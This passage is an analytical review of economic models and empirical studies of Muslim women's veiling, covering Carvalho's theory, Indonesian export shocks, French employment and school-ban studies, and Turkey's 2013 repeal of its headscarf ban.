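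In Young's models people follow a convention because many others do. In Carvalho's model the pressure comes from what others value, so veiling should spread only when values or surroundings change. Carvalho thinks both changed from the 1970s, as religious values grew stronger in many Muslim societies and migration, schooling and paid work brought women into mixed company. In Egypt, for instance, the share of girls enrolled in secondary school rose from 7 per cent in 1950 to 58 per cent in 1987.

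### Why a law can backfire

Carvalho then adds parents who, like Bisin and Verdier's, judge a child by their own values. A parent chooses how much effort $e$ to put into religious education, at a cost $k(e)$, and the child grows up religious with probability $\tau(e)$. A religious parent's best effort satisfies

$$-\tau'(e)\,p\,\lambda_r\,(v_r - v_s) = k'(e),$$

where $v_r$ and $v_s$ are the degrees of veiling that religious and secular children would choose as adults. The effort depends on the difference between them. If a religious daughter would behave just as a secular one would, religious education brings the parent nothing. Secular parents make no effort at all. The share of religious people in the next generation is

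$$q\,\tau(e) + (1-q)\,\tau(0).$$

A law that requires all women to veil and a law that forbids veiling have opposite effects on conduct but the same effect on values. Both make all women dress alike, which removes the difference, so religious parents stop making an effort and the share falls to $\tau(0)$.

That changes if women can respond to a ban by keeping to their own community, where Carvalho assumes there is no temptation. Take the community in the example that is 90 per cent religious. A religious woman will work outside it if the job is worth more than 1.05 to her when she may veil, but it has to be worth more than 1.85 when she may not. For a secular woman the figures are only 0.30 and 0.35. A ban can therefore drive religious women out of jobs that secular women keep:

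| Rule | Chance that a religious daughter does something forbidden | Chance that a secular daughter does | Gain to a religious parent from raising a religious daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, both work outside | 17.5% | 37% | 0.39 |
| Everyone must veil to degree 0.8, both work outside | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Ban, job worth more than 1.85 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ban, job worth between 1.05 and 1.85 | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |

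In the last case, religious parents have more than twice as much reason to teach their religion as they had without a ban, and the next generation is more religious. Where jobs are good enough to keep everyone at work, the same ban makes the next generation less religious. Disapproval then weakens, so a smaller reward is enough to keep women at work later.

These results depend on parents caring about religious education only for its effect on conduct. Carvalho notes that a mother's veil might itself make it easier to pass on her religion, in which case compulsory veiling would spread religious values. His evidence on compulsion is thin. In one survey 49 per cent of Egyptians, whose state did not regulate veiling, read the Qur'an several times a week or more, compared with 25 per cent of Iranians, whose state requires it. Egypt and Iran differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

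The model includes most of the longer loop. The mix of values determines whether the community approves or disapproves of veiling, approval affects payoffs, payoffs affect dress, and differences in dress affect the next generation's values. The model can have more than one resting point, and Carvalho could not rule out endless cycles. But it allows only two possible values, and nobody in it can change what counts as forbidden.

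### Jobs and headscarves in Indonesia

Shofia's *Why Veil?* tests the first link, from incentives to dress. Surveys of veiling are patchy, and women may dress or answer differently for an interviewer, so the study uses registers from Indonesian public high schools, which include a photograph of every pupil. Shofia's team coded about 250,000 of the photographs by hand, from 93 schools in 49 districts of Java and Sumatra, covering 1993 to 2014.

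Districts with more jobs for women might have had more veiling for reasons unrelated to those jobs. Shofia therefore used changes in Indonesia's exports. A boom in tobacco products, an industry where 79 per cent of workers were women, should create more jobs for women than a boom in iron and steel, where 5 per cent were. The effect should also be larger in districts that already specialised in tobacco. For each percentage point that these export changes added to formal employment among women aged 20 to 24, the share of schoolgirls wearing a headscarf rose by 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

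The pattern across districts fits Carvalho's multiplication. The effect was about 3.3 to 3.8 points where men and women often worked in the same industries, and about 1.4 where they mostly worked apart. It was also largest where at least 90 per cent of people were Muslim, partly because the veiling rate counts non-Muslim pupils too. Shofia found no clear link between the export shocks and how religious people said they were or how often they prayed, which suggests that veiling can spread without people's personal faith deepening.

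The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A simple comparison, without the export shocks, gives only 0.15 to 0.18 points. Shofia's main estimates account for a steady trend in each district but not for changes common to all districts in a given year, because the usual method of doing so can mislead when effects differ between places. Accounting for those changes reduces the estimated effect of a given export shock on veiling from 6 points to about 2. Veiling was growing nationwide for other reasons, so the smaller figure may be nearer the truth.

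An effect above one also needs explaining, since it means more girls put on a headscarf than women found jobs. The pupils were mostly 16 to 19 and not yet at work. They may have dressed for the jobs they hoped to get, or copied one another, which Carvalho's model leaves out. Shofia also found that export shocks stopped affecting veiling once about 60 per cent of pupils had veiled in the previous period, and suggests that a sign loses its value when most people display it. Another possible reason is that fewer girls were left to start veiling by then.

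Shofia compares formal work with informal work, which women often do at or near home. Informal work is unrelated to veiling in the simple comparison, as the theory would suggest. But the export shocks hardly affected informal work, so we can't tell from them whether it would have changed how girls dressed.

### When the veil shuts doors

The veil seems to help women into work in Indonesia, but in France veiled women work less. Jacquet and Montpetit (2026), in *Veiling and the Economic Integration of Muslim Women in France*, used a 2008 survey that included 3,003 Muslim women. After controlling for education, children, religiosity and many other factors, they found that women who always wore conspicuous religious dress, nearly always a head covering, were 21.6 percentage points less likely to be working, looking for work or studying than those who wore no religious symbol. This gap is as large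 as the one associated with having 1.2 more children under four.

This contradicts the prediction that women in secular workplaces veil most. Jacquet and Montpetit keep Carvalho's framework but let veiling reduce a working woman's pay. If $w$ is what she would earn uncovered, and full veiling would lose her all of it, her best choice at work satisfies

$$c'(v) = p(r+R) - w,$$

where $r$ is her own religiosity and $R$ that of her surroundings. In the example, the religious woman in the mixed workplace has $p(r+R) = 1.85$, so she goes uncovered at work once $w$ reaches 1.85, and may prefer to stay at home. The extended model can therefore account for Indonesia and for France, but only because the pay that veiling costs a woman can take any value. A researcher has to measure that loss separately before the theory predicts anything about who veils.

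Jacquet and Montpetit's data suggest that the loss is real. Once they held veiling constant, religious women were no less likely to work than others. Work experience did less to bring veiled women into the labour market, though years of schooling showed no such pattern. A woman's own religiosity accounted for about a third of the variation in veiling that their variables explained, more than twice the share of her religious surroundings. That goes against the weight Carvalho puts on the community's opinion. However, they measured her surroundings partly by the number of North African immigrants and mosque places nearby, which are rough guides to what her neighbours think. They also could not tell how much her community had shaped her own beliefs.

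The survey records an association, and women who already preferred to stay at home may be more likely to veil. A French experiment by Anne and colleagues, cited by Jacquet and Montpetit, gives better evidence that dress changes incentives. Apprenticeship applications from veiled candidates received up to 80 per cent fewer replies.

Turkey offers evidence on both links. In 2016 the sociologists Ozan Aksoy and Diego Gambetta used surveys from several countries to test theories of veiling. According to Jacquet and Montpetit, Aksoy and Gambetta's conclusions for Turkey resembled Shofia's for Indonesia. For Belgium, Aksoy and Gambetta had data only on attitudes to veiling in public, not on who veiled. Shofia adds that some of the predictions found little support among less religious women. This is a difficulty for Carvalho's model, which is supposed to explain why secular women veil too.

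Until October 2013 Turkey forbade headscarves in public offices, although about 60 per cent of women wore them. Lu and Yurdakul (2026), in *To Veil or Not to Veil?*, studied what happened when the government lifted the ban. Their labour survey covered 933,810 women between 2010 and 2017 but didn't record who wore a headscarf, so they predicted this from age, education, region and household size, using a smaller survey that did. When they tested the method on women whose dress they knew, it correctly identified 83 per cent of those who veiled and 71 per cent of those who didn't.

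After the repeal, public employment among women predicted to veil rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to other women, from a starting level of about 1.7 per cent. The gain went mostly to educated women, who could qualify for such posts. Some of it came from displacing women predicted not to veil, who moved out of public jobs, so the relative figure overstates how many veiled women gained one. The result still identifies the link from dress to incentives fairly directly, because the law had penalised one kind of dress and the repeal removed the penalty.

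Lu and Yurdakul compared women interviewed shortly before and shortly after the repeal and found no difference in veiling. A later study by Aksoy and Gambetta, which they summarise, suggests that changes in veiling take years. It compared provinces where an Islamic party narrowly won the 2004 local elections with provinces where it narrowly lost. Veiling was no more common in 2008 in the provinces the party had won, but it was more common there by 2013, especially among poorer and less religious women. Here the incentive to veil came from local politics, and less religious women did respond to it.

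### Three answers about French schools

Carvalho suggested studying the law of 2004 by which France banned conspicuous religious symbols in state schools. Ten years earlier, the education minister François Bayrou had sent head teachers a circular telling them to forbid such symbols. Three groups of researchers have now measured the effects of these rules on girls' education, and they disagree:

| | Rule | Who counts as Muslim | Effect on education |
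|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelgadir and Fouka | 2004 law | Women whose fathers were born in the Maghreb or Middle East | 3.9 points more left without any secondary qualification |
| Maurin and Navarrete | 1994 circular | Women whose fathers had an African nationality | 7.8 points more finished high school |
| Montpetit | 1994 circular | Women who say they are Muslim | 11 points fewer finished high school |

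Abdelgadir and Fouka (2019), in *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West*, compared Muslim women young enough to be at school in 2004 with slightly older Muslim women. They then measured this gap against the same gap among non-Muslim women. The younger Muslim women left school with fewer qualifications and were later 3.7 percentage points less likely to have a job. Only 639 pupils arrived with a conspicuous symbol that September, so few confronted the law directly. Abdelgadir and Fouka conclude that closer scrutiny of Muslim girls also harmed those who did not veil. The younger women reported more discrimination at school, but not in shops or on the street.

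Maurin and Navarrete (2022), in *Behind the Veil*, found that the earlier circular coincided with better education and more mixed marriages. Their explanation, in the summary *Effects of Banning the Veil in French Schools*, is that girls had faced trouble at school if they veiled and at home if they didn't. Once the school forbade the veil, parents could no longer blame a daughter for going without it. Carvalho's model cannot account for this, because in it an uncovered woman faces the same disapproval whether or not she had a choice.

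In *Behind the Veil of Origin*, Montpetit (2026) traces the disagreement to how researchers decide who is Muslim. His surveys asked people their religion, which the official labour surveys do not. When he classified the same women by their fathers' nationality or birthplace, the large negative effect became a small positive one that could be due to chance. Many women of North African descent aren't Muslim, and counting them as Muslim can reverse the sign of an estimate. He also found that the affected women were later 10.5 percentage points less likely to be employed.

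His approach also has a weakness, because it groups women by the religion they reported in 2008 or 2019, which, unlike a father's birthplace, can change. If the circular led some women to take up or abandon a religious label, it changed the groups that Montpetit compares. The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because it rests on a few religious groups. With a correction for this and a full set of controls, the chance of seeing an effect this large if there were none is about 12 per cent. He finds no clear effect of the 2004 law, whereas Abdelgadir and Fouka find one for 2004 and none for 1994. On balance, this evidence suggests harm to girls' schooling, but the size and timing of that harm are unsettled.

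The French studies by Montpetit and by Abdelgadir and Fouka agree with Carvalho's prediction that a ban can push women out of public institutions, but they differ from him about the reason. In his model, a religious girl leaves to avoid regret and her community's disapproval. Both studies point instead to discrimination by schools, and Montpetit finds that Muslim boys reported more of it too.

### What happens to values

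The hardest link to test is whether changes in dress alter values. Abdelgadir and Fouka found that affected women identified more strongly with both Islam and France. Religious identity increased more among devout women, and French identity increased more among those already more integrated. Montpetit likewise found a stronger attachment to France, along with more veiling in public and more friendships within the women's own religion. He is less clear about religiosity, writing in his abstract that it was higher and in his introduction that it did not rise sharply. A model with one scale from secular to religious can't easily represent women who become more attached to both Islam and France.

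These results also concern the wrong generation for Carvalho's mechanism, which works through what parents teach. Montpetit found little reaction among parents, who didn't, for example, move their daughters to private schools, where the ban did not apply. But girls who turned 16 soon after 1994 had mostly been raised before the circular. The model predicts how those girls would raise their own children, which none of these studies measures.

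The studies also do not observe the step where a community's values turn into approval or disapproval. Shofia infers it from the share of Muslims in a district, and Jacquet and Montpetit infer it from neighbourhood figures. No dataset here follows the same women's dress, work and beliefs over time. Shofia's photographs stop at the end of school, and the French surveys record veiling only at the time of the interview.

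Laws are also set outside Carvalho's model. In Turkey, however, the repeal was part of the governing party's programme, so voters' values probably helped to change the rule as well as being changed by it. To test the link between dress and values directly, researchers would need to record how much religious teaching parents give before and after a law makes all women dress alike. They would need to do this separately for families whose daughters stay in school or work and families whose daughters withdraw.
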